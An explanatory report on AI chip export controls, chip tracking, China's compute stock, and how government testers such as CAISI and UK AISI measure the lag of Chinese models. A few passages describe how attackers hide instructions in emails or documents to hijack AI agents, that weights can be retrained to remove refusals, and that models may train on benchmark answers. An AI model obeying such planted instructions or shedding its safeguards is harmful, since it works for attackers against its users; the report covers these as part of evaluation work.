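Both sides are guessing how buyers would react. Customers who want the fastest chips currently have few alternatives to Nvidia, so sales would probably not suffer much in the next year or two. The risk of lost sales will grow if Huawei can offer enough chips abroad. Supporters also assume that BIS would approve more exports in exchange for better information, but the March version of the bill does not appear to guarantee that.

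#### Location without use

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. It also argues that tracking would not reveal much, because either an American cloud customer or an intermediary with ties to China could be using a GPU in Singapore.

The first half of the argument is weak, because regulators do not need real-time tracking. Pinging a chip once a week would be enough to notice that a server has moved to Shenzhen. The second half is correct, and better accuracy cannot solve the problem. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats location as one of three things to verify, along with who uses the chips and what they use them for. It selects methods that governments could introduce in about a year. For rented chips, the cloud provider's customer records are a better place to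 start than the chip.

### The Chip Security Act in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Foster and others introduced a version in the House. The original text would have given the industry 180 days to add a "chip security mechanism" to the most advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification.

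The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The revised bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms. These include pings and periodic on-site audits, so the department could implement the law without using pings.

Rehman considers a year far too long, and the growth in chip sales supports this view. If the world's total AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will sell more computing power in that year than in all previous years combined, and exporters could ship their share without any mechanism. However, critics of the original deadline said that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. That objection matters less for a software update, which IAPS thinks could be ready in as little as six months.

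In July 2026, lawmakers moved to attach the bill and two other export control measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Chinese government condemned the plan, saying it would endanger global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026, in the *South China Morning Post*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed on December 3, the day of Huang's testimony.

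The negotiated text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, released on December 8, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to the Reuters report *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. The license requirement would address remote chip rental, which a ping cannot detect.

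None of this was law on December 9. The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee that day and then to both chambers for a final vote, according to the *South China Morning Post*, as relayed by the Swedish site Techkoll (2026).

### Rewards for informants

The Senate passed the whistleblower bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in May 2026. It is not among the three chip measures that Shepardson and Freifeld list as part of the defense bill, so the House may have to vote on it separately.

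BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal export. For the $120 million order of H100s that a Malaysian broker helped smuggle to China, the maximum fine would be $240 million, and an informant who received 10% to 30% of it would get $24 million to $72 million. But a shell company cannot pay a fine that large, so the program would mainly attract informants at large companies that can, such as server makers and established distributors.

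Informants and pings can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A warehouse worker may know that a shipment is going to the wrong country before anyone has switched on a chip, and can report on old chips as easily as new ones. A ping works even when no one involved is willing to inform on the smuggler.

### Chips that the checks would miss

A rule for new exports does not cover chips that have already been exported. Nvidia could offer a software update for some of them, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. Worldwide, this gap would shrink quickly because recently sold chips make up most of the stock. It would last longer in China because the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled in would stay in use until they wore out.

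An owner can also keep a chip offline. A ping cannot locate an offline chip, but the lack of a response is still a lead, because the register shows who last had the chip. The owner can claim that the chip has broken. If 5% of the GPUs in a 10,000-GPU data center fail each year, 500 such claims a year would look normal, and a dishonest owner could add some false ones without attracting attention. A regulator could ask the owner to mail in the dead chips, which is one case where a mail-in inspection makes sense.

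The system does not cover chips made in China. A ping requirement introduced in 2027 would not flag any of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts as available to Chinese companies, because the foreign chips inside China arrived before the rule and the rented ones would pass a location check. The requirement's value to the United States depends on how many chips smugglers would otherwise move from then on.

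## What a chip count says about the AI a country can build

Suppose a government had a perfect count of another country's AI chips. It would still have to work out how large a model the country could train with them. The usual calculation is:

**training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds of training**

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak rate that goes into training the model. Chips lose some of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and some when a failure stops the run and engineers restart it from a saved copy. For 100,000 H100e at 35% utilization for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the result is:

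**100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 operations**

That is slightly more than the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, and a little over half of the 9.4 × 10^26 estimated for GPT-6 Astra. The same chips would need 157 days to reach the GPT-6 Astra estimate.

These figures assume that the developer trains in 8-bit. Estimates of training compute count operations regardless of precision, but an H100 performs only half as many per second in 16-bit as in 8-bit. A developer training in 16-bit would get 2.7 × 10^26 operations in the 90 days and would need 314 days to match GPT-6 Astra. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, counted the runs possible each month at 16-bit rates, to match how OpenAI trained GPT-4. At 8-bit rates, the count would have been more than 40.

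The 90-day training time is also an assumption. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than a year are unlikely under current conditions. A year on 100,000 H100e would give 2.2 × 10^27 operations, so a developer that trains for a year can match one that trains for 90 days on four times as many chips.

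### Two countries with the same total

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries that each have 2 million H100e.

| | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier chips | 300,000, in a handful of data centers | 50,000, spread over several clusters |
| Middle tier | 600,000 H100s and H800s | 450,000 older Nvidia chips and Chinese chips such as the Ascend 910B |
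| Older or weaker chips | 650,000 | About 6.5 million |
| All chips | 1.55 million | About 7 million |

If each frontier chip counts as 2.5 H100e, Nvidiana's best chips could carry out 4 × 10^27 operations in a 90-day run at 35% utilization. Huaweiopolis's could carry out 6.7 × 10^26, but only if someone moved them all to one place.

ChinaTalk concludes that Huaweiopolis cannot train the next generation of frontier models and that more chips would not help. Its best argument is that the network limits how many chips a cluster can usefully have. A country with weaker chips has to split each calculation among more of them, and chips exchange data with one another much more slowly than they read their own memory. Eight linked B200s can read 64 terabytes per second from memory but exchange only 14.4. As a cluster grows, its chips spend more of their time waiting for data, until adding more chips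 no longer helps.

ChinaTalk also points out that the newest chips can do 4-bit calculations, which H100e doesn't account for. This gives Nvidiana an advantage if its developers train or run models in that format.

The argument about memory is weaker, because the Ascend 910C has more memory bandwidth per H100e than Nvidia's B200, about 4 terabytes per second against 3.2. A single B200 reads 8 terabytes per second and a single 910C only 3.2, but comparing per H100e is fairer because the two countries have equal totals in H100e. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, also finds that Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's at serving users, where memory speed matters most, than at training.

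Having chips scattered across several clusters is a handicap, but developers can work around it. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Combining chips from different makers is harder, because the chips use different software, network systems and number formats. Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training a single model on several makers' chips. The 204,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to China's smaller chip designers would therefore add little to the largest training run possible on Huawei's chips, though they could take over other work.

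A country's chips can also be split among many owners. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman described China's compute as split among dozens of developers. The Chinese government could order some of them to pool their chips, so this split may not be permanent.

### Chips that are not training anything

Most AI chips are not training a new model at any given time. In ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese demand, training clusters account for 128,000 H100 equivalents, less than 5% of the 2.8 million available to Chinese companies. The rest serve users, run other software or sit idle. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five leading American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and they use some of that to serve customers.

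Developers also use a lot of compute before the final training run, to test designs and train small trial models, and after it, for further training. Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of a project's total compute. An analyst who divides a country's compute by the amount used in one final run could therefore overestimate, by a factor of at least five, how many new models the country could build.

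A low share of chips used for training is not very reassuring to a rival government, because that share can rise quickly. A state could move chips from running chatbots to a single training run. The main limits would be which of those chips were suitable and how well the state could connect them.

### Software for Chinese chips

Huawei's weak software can prevent a developer from completing a training run. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

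Huawei has since reported reaching 30% of peak speed in a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends. Cunningham uses that figure and assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress 40% to 75% of the time and loses the rest to failures and restarts. Multiplying the two gives an overall utilization of 12% to 22.5%, compared with the 35% in the example above.

Individual chips show the same loss. One Nvidia B300 equals three to five Ascends on paper, but Cunningham estimates that it matches eight to ten in training. An H100e of Ascends therefore does between a third and six tenths as much training as an H100e of Nvidia chips. These are model results rather than measurements, but Chinese developers seem to agree about the direction, since DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

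### Better algorithms

A chip count also goes out of date as developers find ways to train with less compute. One important method is the mixture of experts, in which a model consists of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The compute for training such a model is approximately:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Moonshot has not said how much text it trained K3 on, but Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens and estimates that training took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra and a quarter of the threshold in the reporting rule that the US government proposed in 2024. Yet Western commentators have described K3 as a frontier-class model. Even if Moonshot used several times as much text as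 Cunningham assumes, an analyst who predicted K3's abilities from its training compute would have greatly underestimated them.

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A country with 100,000 H100e could then train a model in 2028 that would have taken 900,000 H100e in 2026. But the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a country whose stock stayed the same would fall further behind the leaders even as its own models improved. A government that fears one particular ability, such as help with making weapons, should therefore worry more each year about a foreign stock that stays the same, while a government that mainly cares about staying ahead can worry less.

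Measuring how well compute predicts ability is difficult because some developers disclose very little. In a survey of large models, Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of several. Using those estimates as evidence that more compute leads to better scores would be circular.

### A forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS study of chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% to be legally imported Nvidia H200s and about 25% to be Ascends made in China. He wrote that the total would be enough to train about six models of Grok 4's scale at the same time.

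If each B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, the forecast comes to 800,000 H100e, or about 133,000 for each of the six models. At 35% utilization, each group of chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months at 8-bit precision or four months at 16-bit. The claim is reasonable as long as all the chips are used only for these training runs.

The imports have fallen far short of Grunewald's 60%, which would be about 480,000 chips. The first licensed H200s reached China in the quarter that ended on July 26 and made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia sold another $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the following quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).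 At about $25,600 per chip, the two quarters' sales come to at most 130,000 chips.

Another 600,000 or so H200s may be in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government has not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the matter. They would cost about $15 billion, far more than Nvidia has reported in sales to China, so either Nvidia has not recorded most of them as Chinese sales or the 600,000 figure is too high. If the chips exist, they can't be used to train AI while they are in storage, but imports will exceed the forecast if the Chinese government lets them in.

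Huawei's production, by contrast, looks likely to exceed the forecast. Grunewald's 25% comes to 200,000 H100e, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 this year. Adding the imported H200s gives about a million H100e, before any smuggled chips or those of smaller Chinese designers. Two large errors have partly canceled out, so the forecast total looks good, and it would still be within its interval if Grunewald counted a B300 as nearly 4 H100e because of its 4-bit speed.

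The difference matters for training because H200s are good training chips and Huawei's are less efficient. About 380,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100e come from Ascend 950PRs, which Huawei designed for processing users' prompts. A government that checked only the total would think the forecast had come true, although China had acquired much less training capacity than the forecast implied.

### Meituan's 50,000 chips

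On June 30, 2026, the Chinese food delivery company Meituan released a model called LongCat-2.0. Meituan claimed it was the first trillion-parameter system trained and run entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*.

Meituan's technical documents are vaguer. The model description, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, mentions "AI ASIC superpods," large groups of linked AI chips, but doesn't name the chipmaker. *LongCat 2.0*, a post on the blog of the software company eesel AI, notes that Meituan's technical post gives the number of chips as over 50,000 but never calls them Chinese.

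An outsider can still test the claim:

1. **Compute.** LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion per token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. By the formula above, this took about 1.0 × 10^25 operations.
2. **Type of chip.** Meituan says its chips have much less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800. This rules out the Ascend 910C and 950, but fits the 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar Chinese chip.
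3. **Time.** A 910B has a 16-bit peak of about 376 trillion operations per second. With Cunningham's range for utilization, 50,000 of them would need 28 to 52 days. Cunningham's central estimate is 33 days, or 1.7 million chip-days, and Meituan reports "millions of accelerator-days."
4. **Supply.** Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs by the end of 2025, so Meituan would have needed one in six.

The claim passes all four tests and is probably true, but it is less impressive than the headline numbers make it seem. Fifty thousand 910Bs amount to only 14,000 to 20,000 H100e, and the training run used about a ninetieth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. The model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and using all of them would have taken 33 times as much training compute. Cunningham reports that LongCat-2.0 scores near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on independent benchmarks, well below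 the leading models.

Meituan's run also doesn't prove that China can do without foreign suppliers. Huawei's older chips relied heavily on foreign dies and memory, so Meituan may have used chips that China would struggle to replace.

Still, Meituan says it completed the run without ever having to return to an earlier saved version because training had gone wrong. Keeping 50,000 weak chips working together for a month or more is difficult, so Meituan's account is evidence against ChinaTalk's verdict on Huaweiopolis, which has 450,000 chips in its middle tier. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 of the newer Ascend 950s, available for much of a year, could support developing a model on the scale of Kimi K3.

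### How much a chip count rules out

The table applies the formula to the chips inside China, assuming a 90-day training run in each row. The last row uses 16-bit precision because the 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek uses for training.

| Chips used | Precision and utilization | Operations | Share of GPT-6 Astra's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.8 million H100e in one run | 8-bit, 35% | 9.7 × 10^27 | 1,030% |
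| 128,000 H100e set aside for training | 8-bit, 35% | 6.9 × 10^26 | 73% |
| 128,000 H100e, all Ascend 910Cs | 16-bit, 12% to 22.5% | 1.2 to 2.2 × 10^26 | 13% to 23% |

The top row is close to a physical limit for a run of that length, and the others depend on guesses about how Chinese companies use their chips. Even the bottom row is at least five times the estimate for Kimi K3. A chip count is therefore more useful for setting an upper bound on the scale of training than for predicting capability, and China's bound is too high to rule out any model trained so far.

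The bound is more useful for a country with few chips. With 10,000 H100e at 35% utilization in 8-bit, a training run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would take more than four years, so a foreign government could rule it out for the near future. But the same stock could complete a run on the scale of Kimi K3 in 40 days.

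## Judging how advanced foreign AI models are

Kimi K3's training compute was a poor guide to how good the model would be, but anyone with enough servers can test it because Moonshot published the model's weights. Several other leading Chinese developers do the same, so a foreign government can test much of China's AI directly. It has far less evidence about models that developers don't release.

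### Tests of released models

The main tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It runs models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. The table lists its main published evaluations of Chinese models.

| Published | Model and developer | Main result |
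|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | Best Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than V3.1 |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | About eight months behind US models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older |
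| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Well behind the best US models at hacking |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | The best open-weight model at hacking |

The first evaluation compared the three DeepSeek models with four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The US models did better in nearly every category, especially software engineering and hacking. GovConExec reported the 20% figure.

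CAISI has since become much faster. Its first report came eight months after R1, while its report on Kimi K3, written with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), came out a week after the model. The Kimi K3 report was also narrower. The overall hacking score in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) depends on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how the center tests an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the tasks, refuse access or substitute a different model. It then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that it had set the model up properly. The setup affected the results, as GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics without a special prompt that Z.ai recommends.

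CAISI also tests for things other than ability, partly because American companies may want to use these models.

- **Censorship.** Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, as CAISI found.
- **Hijacking.** An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it works for the attacker. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, but it withstood automated attempts to find new ones less well than closed US models did.
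- **Safeguards.** GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. It never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw.
- **Cost.** V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.
- **Adoption.** In their first month, users downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking a tenth as often as R1.

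The safeguard results are a best case, since anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

### Turning scores into months

A benchmark score means little to an official who does not know the benchmark. CAISI therefore also reports how many months earlier US models reached the same level. The calculation has five steps:

1. Test many US and Chinese models, old and new, on the same tasks.
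2. Estimate how able each model is and how hard each task is.
3. Plot the ability of the leading US models against their release dates and fit a line.
4. Find when the line reached the Chinese model's ability.
5. Count the months from then to the Chinese model's release.

Step 2 uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams taken by students. CAISI (2026) chose its simplest version. On the rating scale CAISI uses, the model is:

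**chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))**

V4 Pro has an ability score of 800, and GPT-5.5 has a score of 1,260. On a task with a difficulty of 800, V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success and GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier, so the gap is about eight months.

CAISI puts the statistical error in V4 Pro's rating at plus or minus 28 points. The best US rating rose by about 460 points in those eight months, or 58 a month, so the error equals only about half a month of US progress. The choice of benchmarks can shift the result by much more.

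A gap in months is also a poor measure of how much better the leader's models are, because progress is uneven. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a rating of 999 in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 in April. A country that stays eight months behind will therefore be much further behind in ability at some times than at others. The gap also grows by a month every month until the follower releases a better model, so an estimate made on the day of that release shows the gap at its smallest.

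### The latest estimates

Several other organizations publish estimates of how many months models lag behind the frontier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for hacking.

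| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro with US models | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with US models | 6 months overall, 4 at hacking |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
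| Barry | GLM-5.3 with closed models at hacking | 6 to 7 months |

In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

Epoch AI's two averages cover different periods and different groups of models, so they do not contradict each other. An open-weight model can be American, like gpt-oss, and a Chinese model can be closed. A government should look at the gap between open and closed models if it wants to know how soon criminals could get a dangerous ability, and at the gap between American and Chinese models if it is worried about China as a rival.

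Other sources report almost no gap. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed," with the top US model ahead by 2.7% in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

#### Which benchmarks count

CAISI's results for V4 Pro show how the same model can look almost level with the leader or far behind.

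| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

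V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of two percentage points on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks and by 35 on the last three benchmarks in the table. When both models score close to 100%, a benchmark can't show how much better one of them is, so an average that includes many easy benchmarks will make any gap look small.

Percentage differences are even less informative for ratings, because ratings have no natural zero. V4 Pro's rating is 37% below GPT-5.5's. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every rating, neither model would change, but the difference would fall to 20%.

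On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models that were only about two months old. A developer has an obvious reason to choose benchmarks that its model does well on. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, but it still had to decide how to weight them. It gave five subjects equal weight, so abstract puzzles alone counted for a fifth of V4 Pro's result. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 two months later don't include these puzzles, so part of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six may come from leaving out a subject in which V4 Pro did badly.

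The Decoder, a German news site on AI, suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and notes that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap where CAISI shows a growing one. The suspicion is understandable, because when the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates." But the British results support CAISI's, at least on hacking. UK AISI used its own set of 70 short tasks and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, the same model CAISI had matched it with.

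Both agencies may still slightly underrate Chinese models. UK AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, and CAISI tested US models with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores.

#### Training on test material

If a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. The model may then reproduce answers to questions it could not otherwise solve. Testers guard against this by keeping some benchmarks private, as CAISI does with PortBench.

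Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6 (60%) and no better than V4 Pro (44%). One would expect this gap between claim and score if Z.ai had trained, knowingly or not, on material resembling the public benchmarks.

It is not proof, because PortBench may test a skill that Chinese developers have neglected. V4 Pro provides a check, because it scored about the same as GPT-5.4 mini on both the public software benchmark (74% against 73%) and the private one (44% against 41%). If DeepSeek's model had memorized public answers and OpenAI's had not, V4 Pro should have fallen behind on PortBench.

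#### Copying from stronger models

A developer can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges to distill its Claude models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

Distillation could produce a model that does very well on common tasks but badly on those that the copied answers rarely covered. Kimi K3's results fit this pattern. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But when UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it never ran its own code on the target. The best models did so in 20 cases on average.

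The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation for the gap. Moonshot might also have put less effort into hacking than into other skills, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The gap's implications for a government depend on whether Chinese developers rely on distillation. A developer that is six months behind because it needs six months to copy each American model could not overtake the original by copying, and better protection of American models would slow it down. Neither limit would apply to a developer that reached the same point through its own research. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers, along with export controls and the state of Chinese chips.

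### Models that developers keep to themselves

All these figures compare the dates on which developers released their models. Developers finish models earlier, test them, and sometimes restrict or postpone the release. The gap between what two countries actually have is:

**internal gap = public gap + leader's release delay − follower's release delay**

Suppose the best public Chinese models trail the best public American ones by seven months. If American developers hold their models back for four months before release and Chinese developers for one, the real gap is ten months. If a Chinese state project has kept its best model secret for eight months and American developers hold theirs back for one, the real gap is zero.

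The American release delay has probably grown for models that are good at hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that defend software. CAISI tested it, and it scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in that test. Anyone who compared only public models would have missed this part of the American lead. The government's delay of GPT-5.6 that summer had a similar effect.

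Outsiders can see how long Chinese companies wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and these delays are short. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for safety checks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But nobody outside the companies knows how long the models had been ready before they were announced.

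Chinese developers have reason to release their best work quickly because they compete for users, but a military project does not. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese may well "have things privately that are really, really good." He offered no evidence, but China's chip stock is large enough to make it possible.

The US government can correct for the delays before models become public more easily than the Chinese government can, because it can ask American developers what they have not yet released. It then has only the Chinese delay to estimate. An analyst in Beijing has to estimate the American delay from outside, and may know little more about Chinese military projects than the public does.

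### Papers, filings, people and leaks

Technical papers are the easiest source on a developer's methods. Developers write them to impress customers and recruits, so they often leave something out. Moonshot, for example, did not disclose how much text it used to train Kimi K3. If a productive team suddenly stops publishing, it may have started secret work, or its employer may just have become worried about competitors.

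Company filings help show how much money an AI developer has, though a secret government laboratory files no public accounts. Z.ai, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. That would buy about 4,200 H100s if Z.ai spent all of it on chips. But revenue is a poor guide to what such a company can afford, because it can also raise money by selling shares. By July, investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion, so selling new shares worth 1% of the company would pay for another 26,000 H100s.

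Researchers are harder to hide than methods because there are few of them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide could contribute to frontier AI. An intelligence agency could keep a list that long and notice when several people on it moved to the same unknown employer. Job advertisements may reveal an employer's plans earlier.

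Leaks can reveal information that a company would not publish. In 2026, a transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder leaked, and Cunningham discussed it together with Chinese claims about domestic AI hardware. A leaked text can be incomplete or invented, and even a genuine one records only what the speaker wanted that audience to believe. Analysts should therefore look for claims they can check, such as a number of chips, and compare them with production estimates.

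### Why research is harder to detect than weapons programs

Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks in a paper how governments could verify a ban on research that makes AI more capable. The institute wants to prevent the early development of superintelligence. The paper assumes an agreement that does not exist, but much of it also applies to a government that only wants to know what a rival is working on.

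The paper concludes that AI research seems harder to detect than the secret weapons programs of the past. Chips and data centers are the only ingredients that take up much physical space, and research needs relatively few of them. About half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations per experiment. At 40% of their 8-bit peak, eight H100s could do that much work in under two days. A cluster of eight H100s is half the size of the smallest site in Parshall's study of electricity records, so it would be very hard to find.

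Such a small project has limits. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer has to repeat the promising experiments with more chips, and a frontier model still needs a large training run. A rival could hide the discovery of a better method fairly easily but would have more trouble hiding the model built with it.

The paper lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, eight of which concern secret projects. Most of these eight need the other country's cooperation or at least its tolerance. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has ever done so. Without an agreement, the main options are informants and intelligence.

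The US reward program for reports of securities fraud has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For reports of secret AI projects, Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families as well as rewards. Asylum might persuade a researcher who travels abroad, but it would do little for one whose government has taken away their passport.

The intelligence agencies' own methods, such as recruiting sources and following payments for chips or staff, are old and can fail badly. Scher cites a 2004 British inquiry for examples of how agencies looked for secret weapons programs. The government set up that inquiry after investigators failed to find the weapons its agencies had reported in Iraq.

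One of Scher's suggestions for known developers, which needs no informant, is to look for a model that performs better than its compute and the published methods can explain. Such a result is a reason to investigate further, because it may mean that the developer has made a secret discovery. Kimi K3 might look like such a case, given its low estimated training compute, but distillation or an underestimate of its compute could also explain its performance.

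All this may become harder as AI systems do more of the research. A project that relied on them would employ fewer people who might leak information, and it could copy its AI researchers to another building in minutes.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Senior officials in both the outgoing Biden and incoming Trump administrations said it had surprised them, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece written soon afterwards. But DeepSeek had released V3, the model R1 was built on, in December, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used the company's chatbot as early as the fall of 2024.

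The piece argues that there had been earlier signs. Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek in 2023, describing its ambition to build human-level AI and its large new office. Hangzhou, where the company is based, offered AI developers up to $34 million a year in computing vouchers. SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek several times.

Some of these signs look stronger in hindsight than they were. Many Chinese start-ups in 2023 would have had an ambitious founder, friendly press coverage and a 1,950-square-meter office, and the vouchers were open to all of Hangzhou's developers. An agency that followed every company with such signs would have had a long list without knowing which company mattered. SemiAnalysis's articles and V3 itself were much better evidence because they concerned what DeepSeek could do.

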